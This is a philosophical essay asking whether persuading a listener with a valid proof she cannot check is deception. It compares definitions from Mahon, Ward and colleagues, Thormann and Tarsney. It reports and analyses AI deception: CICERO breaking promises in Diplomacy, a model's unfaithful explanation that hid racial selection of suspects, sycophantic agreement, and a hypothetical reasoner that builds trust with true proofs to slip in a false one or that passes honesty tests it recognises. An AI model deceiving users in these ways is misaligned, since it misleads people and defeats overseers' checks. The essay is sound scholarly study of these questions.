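# Is it deception to persuade someone with a sound argument she cannot check?

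## The case of the proof that the listener cannot check

Deception usually leaves its victim with a false belief. For example, a salesman hides a car's rust, and the buyer believes the car is in good condition. Philosophers have mostly argued over whether the deceiver must also intend the result, and whether silence or a true statement can deceive. But a speaker who reasons far better than the listener can persuade her of something true with a correct argument she cannot check, when she might have accepted an incorrect one just as readily. Whether this is deception is a less familiar question.

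Suppose a listener, Ada, thinks a mathematical statement, P, is as likely to be true as false. Her credence in P, the strength of her belief in it, is 0.5 on a scale from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). A much more capable reasoner, human or machine, gives her a valid proof of P. She reads what she can of it and finds nothing wrong, but she cannot verify it. Her credence rises to 0.98.

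That is a bigger jump than it looks. In betting terms Ada has gone from even odds to odds of 49 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising credences, says that the new odds equal the old odds times a factor for the strength of the evidence. The factor is the probability of meeting with such an argument if P is true, divided by the probability of meeting with it if P is false:

0.98 / 0.02 = (0.5 / 0.5) × 49

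Ada is therefore treating the argument as 49 times likelier to come her way if P is true. Had she followed every step, the proof itself would have justified that and more. She did not, so the 49 has to come from somewhere else, chiefly from her view of how often a reasoner like this one produces convincing arguments for false statements. (Textbook probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start, so an ideally rational agent would never have been at 0.5. Ada is an ordinary person who has not worked out everything that follows from what she accepts.)

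An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All odd numbers are prime; 7 is odd; therefore 7 is prime" is valid but unsound, because 9 is odd and not prime. Its conclusion is still true, so an unsound argument can lead someone to a true belief.

Mathematics has an exact definition of proof, which David Hilbert gave about a hundred years ago and Nesterov (2026) recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?*. A proof is a sequence of formal statements ending in the statement proved. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A, then B", which together yield B. Each step is therefore easy to check, however deep the theorem. If the axioms are true, a valid proof is also sound, so in mathematics the two words are nearly interchangeable. Outside mathematics, a valid argument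 can be unsound because its premises are false. For example, an explanation of why a drug works may reason correctly from wrong measurements.

### Four versions of the case

Ada's credence can rise from 0.5 to 0.98 in quite different circumstances, and whether persuading her is deception depends on which ones we mean.

1. The proof is valid, its conclusion is true, and the reasoner has a good track record: on questions that people could check, it has nearly always been right.
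2. The proof is valid and its conclusion is true, but the reasoner has no known track record.
3. The proof is flawed and its conclusion is false, yet it looks just as good to Ada as the valid proof did.
4. The conclusion is true, but the reasoner supports it with a simplified explanation that is not its real reason.

The proof may be word for word the same in versions 1 and 2, but Ada's belief rests on different grounds. In version 1 she relies on the reasoner's record. If 98 of every 100 comparable statements it has argued for turned out to be true, the record supports a confidence of about 0.98 in P. In version 2 she reaches the same confidence based on little more than how the proof looks. Even in version 1 she has to assume that the record applies to P, because it covers only questions that somebody could check, and P may not be one of them. A reasoner that is right about checkable questions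 could be less accurate, or less honest, about the rest.

A mathematical statement cannot be true in one version and false in another, so version 3 has to concern a different statement, Q, to which Ada also gave a credence of 0.5. The reasoner may know that its proof of Q is flawed, or it may have made an honest mistake. Either way, for Ada, reading the bad proof of Q is just like reading the good proof of P. Anyone who says that the reasoner deceived her about Q but not about P therefore has to point to something she had no access to, such as whether the conclusion was true or what the reasoner knew. It will be hard to treat the two cases differently if all that matters is what the experience was like for her.

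Version 4 will be familiar to anyone who has taught. A reasoner that reached P through thousands of pages of proof might offer Ada two pages and an analogy. This explanation follows a different line of reasoning from the proof, and it may not be a good one. An outline, by contrast, would follow the proof's reasoning but leave out steps. Ada ends up with a true belief about P, but if she takes the analogy for the reasoner's own reason, she also has a false belief about why the reasoner accepts P.

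### Three ways of being beyond checking

Ada "cannot check" the proof in the sense that she cannot confirm by her own reasoning, without experts, software or other outside help, that the argument is sound. This can happen in at least three ways.

An argument may be too long for the listener to check in her lifetime. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version is about 60,000 pages long. At a page a day, a reader would need 164 years. Spot checks would be unlikely to find a single error. If exactly one page had a fatal error, someone who read 600 pages chosen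 at random would have a 1% chance of reading that page.

The argument may instead use concepts that Ada cannot acquire, in which case more time would not help her. Someone who doesn't understand limits can copy out a calculus proof line by line and still not see why it works. That person can usually take a course, but a far abler reasoner might have ideas that no human being could learn. We don't know whether such ideas exist. Even if they do, Ada could in principle check a mathematical proof that relied on them. She understands P itself, and if she also accepts the axioms, someone could spell the proof out in Hilbert's small steps, which she could follow one at a time without the concepts used to find it. The proof would be enormously long, and at the end she would know that P follows from the axioms but not understand why.

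An argument can also rest on evidence that Ada cannot reach, such as readings from an instrument that only the reasoner operates, a closed archive, or a calculation that ran for months on hardware she will never have. She may then follow every inference and confirm that the argument is valid, but she cannot confirm that it is sound, because she depends on the reasoner for the premises. This difficulty is rare with pure proofs but common with correct explanations of, for example, why a bridge fell down or why a patient recovered.

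The differences matter for any definition of deception that depends on what Ada would think in a better position than her actual one. More time would help, up to a point, if the proof is too long, and opening the archive would help if she lacks evidence, but neither would give her a concept she is unable to form. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, counts as evidence only information available to humanity as a whole, so the better position he describes would not include records that the reasoner keeps to itself.

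The question has become practical because AI systems now produce proofs that few people, or none, can follow. Alpöge published his as 17 million lines of code for Lean, software that mechanically checks every step of a formal proof. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software and its library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof and looked forward to work that would explain its ideas. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports a journalist's prediction that, if the code passed its checks, mathematicians would probably accept the result before anyone understood it. Shorter accounts have begun to appear, but the one by Holtz (2026), *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, does not derive a key arithmetic bound. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), however,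 hold that a theorem earns belief only after people have read it, criticised it and absorbed it into their own work. They argue this in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against OpenAI's earlier release of 722 AI-written manuscripts. By their standard, Ada's confidence of 0.98 is premature, as is that of nearly everyone else.

### Persuading, manipulating and deceiving

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, defines persuasion as influence that works through a person's thinking or decision-making and that she could in principle resist. Manipulation is influence that works on a person in a faulty way, for instance by covertly exploiting a weakness in how she decides. It need not leave her with a false belief, whereas deception, as most people use the word, does.

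Ada fits awkwardly into this scheme. Jones and Bergen distinguish "rational persuasion", which relies on transparent argument that anyone can question, and add that people persuaded in this way understand how and why their beliefs have changed. The proof in version 1 is open to inspection and contains only good reasoning, but Ada does not understand why P is true. If she is candid with herself, she may understand that she changed her mind because a much better reasoner gave her something that looked like a proof. It is not obvious whether that is enough understanding for rational persuasion. Jones and Bergen allow that there may be no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion. Their example is the selective use of facts to support a case, which, like the proof, involves no false statement.

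"Deceive" is also normally a success word. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, James Mahon follows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in classing it as an achievement verb, one that applies only if a particular result comes about. Just as a doctor can treat a patient without curing her, a liar can lie to someone without deceiving her, because she may not believe him. So whether the reasoner deceived Ada is a separate question from whether it tried to. If it meant to fool her about P but accidentally gave a valid proof of a true statement, it would have tried to deceive her about P and failed.

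Anyone who makes a charge of deception also has to say which belief it concerns. Mahon points out that a speaker can deceive an addressee about something other than what he says, for example by telling the truth in a fake accent. In version 4, where P is true, the charge would most naturally concern the explanation, or the reasoner's motives for giving it. Even in version 1, Ada might falsely believe that she has followed the proof, when she has only failed to find a mistake in it.

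There are four main answers to the question about Ada. The oldest defines deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. By that definition, the reasoner in version 1 has not deceived her about P, however little of the proof she could check. A second answer, Tarsney's, depends on whether a statement tends to move the listener away from what she would endorse after seeing the available information and having adequate time to think. A statement can do this even when the belief it produces is true. A third depends on whether the reasoner engaged Ada's judgement or bypassed it. The fourth treats the case as ordinary trust in an authority, like a patient's trust in a doctor whose reasoning she could not reproduce. The track record, which is the difference between versions 1 and 2, matters most to people who hold this fourth view and makes no difference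 to those who look only to truth and intent.

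## The view that truth and intent decide

The oldest of the four answers rests on what Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the traditional definition of deception. It narrows the dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false". Under the dictionary definition, a white object would deceive us whenever it looked red in odd light, and so would a woman who announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, to a man who thinks she means C. S. Lewis. The traditional definition has four conditions: the listener ends up with a false belief, the speaker caused it, the speaker knew or believed that it was false, and the speaker caused it on purpose.

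In version 1, Ada's new belief, P, is true, so the reasoner has not deceived her about P even if it is malicious. An honest reasoner would not have deceived her even if P had been false, because it would only have made a mistake. The verdict is the same in version 2, because a track record is not part of the definition.

In Version 3, the flawed proof of the false statement Q, the reasoner deceived Ada about Q only if it believed that Q was false. Knowing that the proof was flawed isn't enough. If it was convinced of Q on other grounds and offered a bad proof because that was quicker, it deceived her about the proof but was mistaken about Q. If it had no opinion about Q, then by the traditional wording it did not deceive her about Q, which seems too lenient. Mahon reports a similar example, in which Michael has no belief about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe,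 when it is dangerous. The philosopher Thomas Carson therefore requires only that the speaker not believe the statement to be true. Mahon doesn't find the objection compelling, but Carson's change would matter for a machine that produced convincing proofs with no settled view on whether their conclusions were true.

In version 4, where the reasoner offers an analogy that is not its real reason, any deception must concern the explanation, and the explanation need not contain a false sentence. One of Mahon's examples is a woman whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She answers, truthfully, that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, although she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a statement a palter. The reasoner's analogy could likewise be accurate throughout and still deceive Ada about why the reasoner accepts P, if the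 reasoner meant her to take the analogy for its reason. Even valid proofs can be used to deceive. A reasoner might prove fifty true theorems to win Ada's confidence, planning to exploit it with a false fifty-first. It would have deceived her about what kind of adviser it was, though not about any of the fifty theorems.

Some philosophers have widened the definition to include keeping someone in a false belief, making her lose a true one, or preventing her from gaining one. None of these changes affects the verdict on P in version 1. Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, treat it as uncontroversial that a deceiver must either weaken, remove or prevent a true belief, or create, sustain or strengthen a false one. Ada's credence in a true statement rose from 0.5 to 0.98, which is the opposite of these effects.

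Philosophers agree less about whether deception requires intent. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, agrees with what he calls the vast majority of thinkers that it does. Seana Shiffrin, whose account Fehige and Wessels discuss, disagrees. Her example is an advertisement stating that hospitals recommend acetaminophen, "the aspirin-free pain reliever in Anacin-3", more than any other pain reliever. Readers tended to conclude that hospitals most often prescribed the Anacin-3 brand, which was false. Shiffrin thinks the advertiser deceived them even if it didn't mean to, because it failed in a duty to take care over what they would come to believe. Fehige and Wessels ask why unintended deception must involve a breach of duty, given that Shiffrin accepts that intended deception can be permissible.

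Shiffrin's account would count some honest mistakes as deception. A reasoner that sent Ada its proof of Q without checking it, knowing that she couldn't check it either, might have deceived her through carelessness. But Shiffrin, too, requires a false belief, so version 1 is still not deception about P.

### Definitions written for machines

Whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions is controversial, so several researchers have revised the definition of deception. Their definitions still require the listener to have a false belief, but replace the speaker's state of mind with something easier to observe.

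Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, stay closest to the traditional definition. A structural causal game is a diagram of what each player observes, chooses and gains, with probabilities attached. One can use it to work out what a player would have done if something had been different. In their main example, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and the enemy doesn't know which. The defender either holds its ground or retreats, and the enemy then decides whether to attack. The enemy scores 1 point for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone. The defender scores 2 points for escaping attack, plus 1 for retreating if it is weak or holding its ground if it is strong.

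The game has an equilibrium in which the defender always holds its ground and the enemy attacks only if it sees a retreat. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. A weak defender scores 2 by bluffing and would score 1 by retreating. When the defender holds its ground, the enemy does best not to attack, because nine defenders in ten are strong.

Ward and colleagues say that a speaker deceives a target about a statement if the statement is false, the target believes it, the speaker does not, and the speaker intends to bring about the target's decision. They infer belief from behaviour, so a player believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement to be true and would have acted differently had it known the statement to be false. The enemy believes that the defender is strong, because it holds off as it would if it knew this, and would attack if it knew the defender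 was weak. The defender does not count as believing that it is strong, because it holds its ground either way. It also intends the enemy to hold off, because a weak defender would have retreated and collected the extra point if the enemy had been going to hold off anyway. The bluff is therefore deception when the defender is weak, since the enemy's belief is then false.

This definition of belief has the odd consequence that Ada does not believe P if nothing she ever does depends on it, even if she nods at the proof. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions. They also note that treating belief as all or nothing may be less precise than using a scale. An all-or-nothing account would leave out much of what happened to Ada, whose credence rose by 0.48.

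Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count a system as deceptive if it regularly leads others into false beliefs because this serves some end other than truth. They look for a pattern of behaviour and don't require the system literally to have beliefs or goals. One of their examples is CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. But they also include language models' tendency to repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis, which we would normally call a mistake if a person did it.

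By this definition, a single bad proof of Q would not show that the reasoner was deceptive. But if its developers had trained it to win approval for its proofs, and it regularly won approval for flawed ones, it would be deceiving its listeners even if it had never noticed an error. Park and colleagues also count "unfaithful reasoning" as deception, which resembles version 4. In one of their examples, a model asked to predict who had committed a crime gave an elaborate explanation of its choice, but measurements showed that it had picked suspects by race.

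In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) says that a system capable of deception must at least be able to produce false beliefs in others, or stop them from acquiring true ones, to achieve its own goals. If a reasoner gave Ada an analogy to keep her from learning its real reason, and this served its goals, it might therefore qualify even if she formed no false belief about that reason. Dung then compares systems that meet the minimum condition on five dimensions, including skill and awareness of their situation. A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), again describes systems that induce false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit them.

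Ada's belief in P falls outside all these definitions, because it is true.

### Telling deception from error

Definitions of deception that leave out what the speaker believes have trouble with honest mistakes. Thormann gives an example in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*. It is Monday, but Mary's phone shows Tuesday. She tells her friend John to hurry, or they will be late for the Tuesday seminar. John laughs at her for not knowing the days of the week. Mary hates it when he belittles her, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe it is Tuesday.

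Mary was wrong, but she didn't deceive John. Yet she meets Dung's condition, because she caused a false belief that served her goal of not looking foolish. Thormann argues that she also meets Tarsney's, which covers statements that tend to move the listener away from what she would believe if better informed. Thormann gives a similar example of a language model that has wrongly learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji. It tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a forum post as evidence. The user is convinced and pleased, but the model has only passed on its own error.

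As Thormann says, neither Dung nor Tarsney was offering a full definition of deception. Dung was describing a minimal capacity, and Tarsney a kind of statement. Dung also accepts that if a system has beliefs, they matter more than whether the falsehood was useful to it. The example therefore shows only that their conditions are not a complete account.

Mary gained nothing from the falsity of John's belief, since she would have shown him the phone on a real Tuesday too. This doesn't save the behavioural approach, because many deceivers would also act the same way if their claims were true. A salesman who praises every car on the lot, for example, praises the good ones as well as the bad. Mary differs from such deceivers because she would have kept the phone in her pocket if she had known it was Monday. To discover this, we have to imagine changing what she knows while keeping the day the same.

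Ward and colleagues account for honest error by defining belief in terms of what someone would do if he knew the truth. In their example, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate wrongly calls a ball in on one of the rare bad occasions. The player believes him, as he intended. But the umpire would have called the ball out had he known it was out, so he believed his own call and did not deceive anyone. Behaviour can therefore separate deception from error if it includes what the speaker would do with better information. In Ada's case, someone could point out the flaw in the proof of Q and see whether the reasoner withdraws the proof.

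A very capable reasoner might withdraw the proof only because it recognises the test. Thormann notes that skilled deception may look exactly like honesty from the outside, so he proposes a definition that refers to states inside the system. These states, which he calls g-beliefs and g-desires, are simpler counterparts of belief and desire. Together they cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if its g-beliefs are true, and changing either can change the behaviour. Even a thermostat has them to a small degree. It turns the heating on if it registers 17 degrees and its target is 20, and raising the reading or lowering the target can turn the heating off.

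By Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone if three things hold:

1. Its behaviour causes her to believe something false, or stops her from believing the corresponding truth.
2. The system g-believes that the thing is false.
3. It behaves this way because it g-desires that she believe the falsehood (or miss the truth) and g-believes that the behaviour will have this effect.

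A thermostat can't do this because it has no states that represent what anyone else believes. The model that believes in the seahorse emoji fails the second condition, and so does a reasoner that made an honest mistake about Q. Version 1 fails the first condition because P is true.

### Why motive seems to matter

A physics teacher tells a class that electrons circle the nucleus of an atom as planets circle the sun. She knows this isn't right, but her pupils aren't ready for the quantum account, and the picture will help them learn it later. Few people would call this deception. Another teacher says the same thing to a pupil who is competing with the teacher's own daughter for a scholarship. He knows the interviewers will ask about atoms and mark down anyone who gives that answer. He has deceived the pupil. Yet both teachers used the same words, and their pupils could have come away with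 the same beliefs. If the two cases differ, the difference must lie in what the teachers were trying to do.

This is a strong argument for including intent, but it is also awkward for the traditional definition. The kindly teacher knows that the planetary picture is false, and she deliberately teaches it. But she intentionally causes a false belief only if she is aiming at the false part. She wanted the pupils to have a picture they could use, and she would have been delighted if they had understood from the start that it was only rough. That understanding would have ruined the other teacher's plan, because he needed his pupil to be wrong. Her pupils' error was a by-product. Ward and colleagues make a similar distinction in their definition of intention, which excludes side effects that were no part of the agent's reason for acting.

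We can apply the same test to the reasoner in version 4 by asking whether its purpose would be defeated if Ada learned that the analogy was not its real reason for accepting P. It would be if the reasoner wanted to hide a method or an embarrassing gap in its own understanding, but not if it only wanted to give her some feel for the result. Some cases fall in between, such as a teacher who wants the class to take the planets literally because doubters ask tiresome questions. By the traditional definition she deceives them, though for a trivial reason.

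Intent also helps with a more general difficulty, which is that almost any statement will mislead someone about something. Once Ada accepts P, she will revise her views on related questions, and some of the revisions will be wrong. She may become more confident of a related conjecture that is false, or assume that the proof was hard to find when it took the reasoner a second. A sufficiently capable reasoner could predict some of these errors. If knowingly contributing to any false belief counted as deception, nearly everything it told her would be deceptive. Requiring it to mislead her about everything would be too strict, because nothing it told her would then count as deception.

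So anyone who alleges deception has to say which question the listener was deceived about. On the traditional view, it is the question the speaker was trying to make her get wrong. Anyone who leaves intent out of the definition has to choose the question another way, for instance by what the listener asked.

### Deceiving someone into a true belief

The hardest cases for this view are those where a speaker cheats but the listener ends up believing the truth. Suppose the reasoner is certain that P is false but wants Ada to believe it. It invents a proof whose flaw she can't detect, and her credence in P rises to 0.98. But P is in fact true. The reasoner surely tricked her, but it is less clear whether it deceived her.

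Mahon discusses a similar case from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Fascist guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards that he is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. By the traditional definitions, Ibbieta lied to the guards but did not deceive them about where Gris was.

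The same reasoning gives a fairly satisfying answer about Ada. The reasoner deceived her about the proof, which she wrongly believes is valid, and about its own opinion, since she wrongly assumes that it accepts P. It used these false beliefs to get her to believe P, which is true. We can therefore say that it deceived her *into* believing P, but not that it deceived her *about* P.

Luck still plays a large part in whether the reasoner deceives Ada. Suppose it also gives her an invented proof of Q, which it rightly believes to be false. Its aim and method were the same both times, and Ada noticed no difference, yet it deceived her only about Q. Defenders of the traditional view can accept this. A gunman who misses has the same intentions as one who hits, but we still distinguish attempted murder from murder. If we want to blame the reasoner equally for both proofs, we can blame it for trying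 to deceive Ada.

The answer depends on finding a false belief somewhere along the way, and the listener may have very few. The philosopher Don Fallis has described what Mahon calls an "altruistic lie", an untruth told to a distrustful listener so that she will believe the truth. Suppose Ada thinks the reasoner always tells her the opposite of what it believes. It believes P, so it tells her that P is false. She correctly concludes that P is true and that the reasoner believes it. Her only false belief is about what the reasoner was trying to achieve.

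In another case, Ada may not make even that error. Suppose the reasoner gives her a valid proof only because it is the most persuasive text available, and would have given her an invalid one just as readily. If she assumes that it chose the proof because it was valid, she has a false belief about its motives, and the reasoner may have counted on that. If she has no opinion about its motives, she may not be wrong about anything. By the traditional definition, the reasoner has then not deceived her at all, however little it cared about the truth.

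Fehige and Wessels do not discuss a case like this, but their reason for treating false belief as special bears on whether that result is wrong. Most people want, for its own sake, not to be wrong, so a false belief frustrates one of their desires even before it has any bad effects. Ada's desire not to be wrong about P is satisfied. She may also want to understand why P is true, and a reasoner can frustrate that desire without misleading her. On their theory this would harm her too, but in a different way from a false belief.

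One could still call the indifferent reasoner reckless or manipulative. The choice of word affects how seriously to take the charge. Cohen argues that deception is normally morally worse than manipulation, which is often permissible.

### What the view costs

Someone has to know what is true to apply the traditional definition, so Ada cannot apply it herself. The verdicts on P and Q differ because P is true and Q is false, which is what she needed help finding out. In mathematics, she can sometimes use a proof assistant to find out. A proof assistant could not determine whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and a regulator enforcing a ban on AI deception would need an official answer to many such questions.

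This doesn't show that the definition is wrong. It can be very hard to establish whether someone died of poisoning, and that is no reason to define poisoning differently. But a rule that nobody can apply offers little protection. One solution would be to forbid attempts to deceive, which Thormann describes as cases where the second and third conditions hold, whether or not the listener ends up with a false belief. The regulator would then need to know only what the system took to be true and what it was trying to make people believe.

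The regulator would then not have to rule on the minimum wage, but it would have to find out what was going on inside a machine. Park and colleagues think this is less mysterious than it sounds. They point to functionalism, the dominant view in cognitive science and philosophy, which holds that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. On that view, a machine could have beliefs without a brain and probably without consciousness. They add that some functionalists require internal representations of the right kind as well as complex behaviour.

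Researchers have looked for such representations. In one experiment that Thormann describes, language models judged true and false statements after being told either to answer honestly or to lie. Each of the four combinations left a distinguishable pattern of activity inside the models. When the researchers replaced a lying model's late-stage patterns with those from honest answers, it answered honestly, so the patterns helped to cause the lies. Thormann does not think this is enough to show strategic deception, because it is still unclear whether the lies depended on any representation of what the listener would come to believe. The Alignment Forum post *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* argues that even with many more findings about how models work internally, we probably still couldn't build a reliable detector, because nobody knows how to infer a model's intentions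 from its algorithms.

Tarsney avoids the problem by leaving the speaker's mental states out of his account. He points out that a system able to persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous whatever its mental states. Thormann agrees, but replies that these states are worth looking for because a system that tracks its listeners' beliefs can adapt its story to each of them, which makes it more likely to succeed. Thormann suggests searching a model for signs that it represents another agent as acquiring a true or a false belief, then interfering with those signs to see whether the model becomes worse at deceiving. The search would have to distinguish true beliefs from false ones, because an honest teacher also tracks what her pupils are coming to believe and chooses her words accordingly.

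## The view that the listener's better-informed judgement decides

Tarsney asks whether the listener would endorse her new belief if she were better informed, not what the speaker believed or whether the new belief is true. He proposed this test for AI systems, which he thinks should meet stricter standards than people apply to one another.

People tolerate a good deal of mild deception. A lawyer may tell a jury that he is confident of an acquittal when he isn't, and a car maker may advertise a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a more credible one. Tarsney thinks we can live with this partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence and verbal skill. Cheating someone out of her life savings is much easier with outright lies than with carefully chosen truths. A machine that reasoned and wrote far better than its readers might be able to do it with truths alone.

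### Three requirements

He thinks a definition of AI deception should cover misleading truths, avoid ascribing mental states to machines, and judge the listener's beliefs by her own standard instead of an outsider's.

True statements often mislead. A politician says that some people may have to pay higher taxes under his plan, knowing that everyone will. A news channel repeatedly reports crimes by members of a certain group, and its viewers conclude that the group is unusually criminal, though no presenter says so. On such cases Tarsney differs from *Truthful AI* (2021), which proposes standards of truthfulness for what AI systems say. It mainly targets the "negligent falsehood", a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have worked this out. Users could guard against subtler deception by asking the system follow-up questions, such as whether they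 would change their minds after researching the topic themselves for a day.

Tarsney thinks this is useful but insufficient. Nobody can question an advertisement, and a capable system might discourage the right questions or give true but misleading answers. The question about a day's research would also be awkward in Ada's case, because an honest reasoner might have to tell her that the research would leave her much less sure of P than its proof did.

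Tarsney wants to count as deception a slander that a language model invents, even if nobody intended it, and the thousands of misleading personalised messages that a political campaign may send out, even if none of its staff has read them. Thormann replies that a definition based on effects alone also covers mere reflexes. For example, a model may agree with a user's mistake only because its training penalised contradiction, without aiming to make him believe anything. That is a reason to want a separate term for strategic deception, but it hardly matters for Tarsney's purpose, since the agreement misleads the user either way.

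The requirement about the listener's own standard matters most for Ada. One could instead call a statement deceptive if it leads people to believe what is false, or what the evidence doesn't support. Jones and Bergen, whose own definition relies on falsity, admit that falsity is hard to establish. Tarsney has a different worry, that a system built to give people correct beliefs might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that they would go on believing, rightly, that vaccines are generally safe. An objective standard would permit this and perhaps even require it. To distinguish such well-meant concealment from the malign kind, the system's developers or regulators would in practice have to decide which beliefs are justified and what is good for people.

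### Semi-ideal conditions

By Tarsney's definition, a statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. A statement can be of any length, so a whole proof counts as one. The listener is in semi-ideal conditions if:

1. someone has presented her with all the available information relevant to the question; and
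2. she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the question is.

The available information is whatever humanity as a whole can access, mostly records such as documents, images and recordings. A proof therefore counts if the reasoner has published it, but not if it has shown it only to Ada.

These conditions fall short of what philosophers usually call ideal in four ways, and each affects Ada. She has seen only public information, which may not include everything relevant. She has been given the records but may not have learned what they show, so she could have a valid proof of P on her desk and still not know P. She may reason badly. Her time and other resources are limited.

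"Endorse" here means "recommend". The better-informed Ada advises her actual self to hold the belief that would be rational, or otherwise appropriate, for someone in Ada's real situation. This is usually the belief she would hold herself. Tarsney took the idea from ethical theories about what an idealised version of a person would advise her to do. In an earlier draft he asked what the idealised person would do herself, but that can give bad advice. For example, Ada may need to look for more information before she acts, but an idealised Ada who already has all of it would have no reason to look.

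The definition concerns what statements *tend* to do, so a statement can be deceptive even if a particular listener dismisses it. The verdict is also always relative to a question, so the proof might be deceptive with respect to P but not with respect to anything else.

### How far the proof moves Ada

Suppose there is little public evidence about P. Computers have confirmed P in many particular cases. Experts can follow parts of the reasoner's proof but disagree about the rest, and no proof assistant has checked it. After two years studying this evidence, Ada would endorse a credence of 0.6 in P.

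Ada started at 0.5, which is 0.10 away from the 0.6 she would endorse. The proof took her to 0.98, which is 0.38 away. Tarsney explicitly allows for this case. If the listener would endorse a higher credence than she has, a statement can mislead her by lowering her credence, or by raising it so far that she ends up further from the endorsed figure than she began. With these numbers, any argument that takes Ada above 0.7 is deceptive, however good it is.

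For questions with more than two answers, he suggests a standard measure of the distance between sets of probabilities, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence. It also works for two. For each possible answer, divide the endorsed probability by the actual one and take the natural logarithm. Then average the logarithms, weighting each by the endorsed probability. The result, in units called nats, is the extra surprise that Ada should expect on average if the endorsed probabilities are the right ones. Before and after she reads the proof, it comes to:

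0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.5) ≈ 0.02

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.98) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.02) ≈ 0.90

Most of the increase comes from the last term. The better-informed Ada thinks there is a 40% chance that P is false, but the actual Ada has lowered her estimate to 2%.

| Ada's credence in P | Distance from 0.6 | Divergence from 0.6 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
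| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | infinite |

Kullback–Leibler divergence isn't symmetrical, and Tarsney does not specify a direction. Measured the other way round, from the actual credences to the endorsed ones, the figure rises from 0.02 to 0.42, so the verdict on the proof is the same. In other cases the choice of measure matters. Suppose Ada would endorse a credence of 0.9 and an argument moves her from 0.8 to 0.99. By simple distance she ends up slightly closer (0.09 away instead of 0.10), but by the divergence in the table she ends up much further away (0.14 instead of 0.04), because that divergence is large when someone is nearly certain despite a real chance of being wrong. A regulator would have to pick a measure before it could say whether the argument was deceptive.

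The proof can be deceptive without being manipulative. Tarsney similarly calls a statement manipulative if it tends to lead the listener to a choice that her better-informed self would think worse than the one she would otherwise have made. Suppose Ada can take a bet that wins her £9 if P is true and costs her £11 if it is false. At her original probability of 0.5, she would decline, because she would lose £1 on average. After the proof raises it to 0.98, she accepts. Her better-informed self, at 0.6, would also accept, because she would gain £1 on average, so the proof has improved her decision. If she instead stood to win £10 or lose £30, she should still decline at 0.6, and the proof would have been manipulative because it led her to accept a bad bet, even though it was valid and P was true.

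### The valid proof as an objection

If the proof counts as deceptive, many people will conclude that something is wrong with the definition. Their argument can run as follows:

1. Under semi-ideal conditions, Ada would endorse a credence of only 0.6 in P. (This premise carries the weight.)
2. The reasoner's proof tends to move her credence from 0.5 to 0.98, which is further from 0.6.
3. A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the listener's belief further from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.
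4. So, by this definition, the proof is deceptive with respect to P.
5. But an honest speaker who gives someone a valid proof of a true statement has not made a deceptive statement about it.
6. So the definition is mistaken.

The arithmetic is indisputable, and premise 3 states the definition. One could reject premise 5 and accept that a valid proof can be deceptive. Tarsney says he is willing to widen the notion of deception to cover behaviour that we wouldn't ordinarily call deceptive in a human. But he had in mind techniques such as selecting facts to mislead, whereas the reasoner has given Ada the best possible reason to believe P.

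The remaining claim is about what she would endorse, which needn't be exactly 0.6 for the proof to count as deceptive. By simple distance, the proof is deceptive if she would endorse anything below 0.74, the midpoint between 0.5 and 0.98. By the divergence in the table, the threshold is about 0.83. But for some proofs she cannot check, she would surely endorse more than that. For example, anyone who looks into the Riemann hypothesis will find the Lean code and the Lean maintainers' declaration of full confidence.

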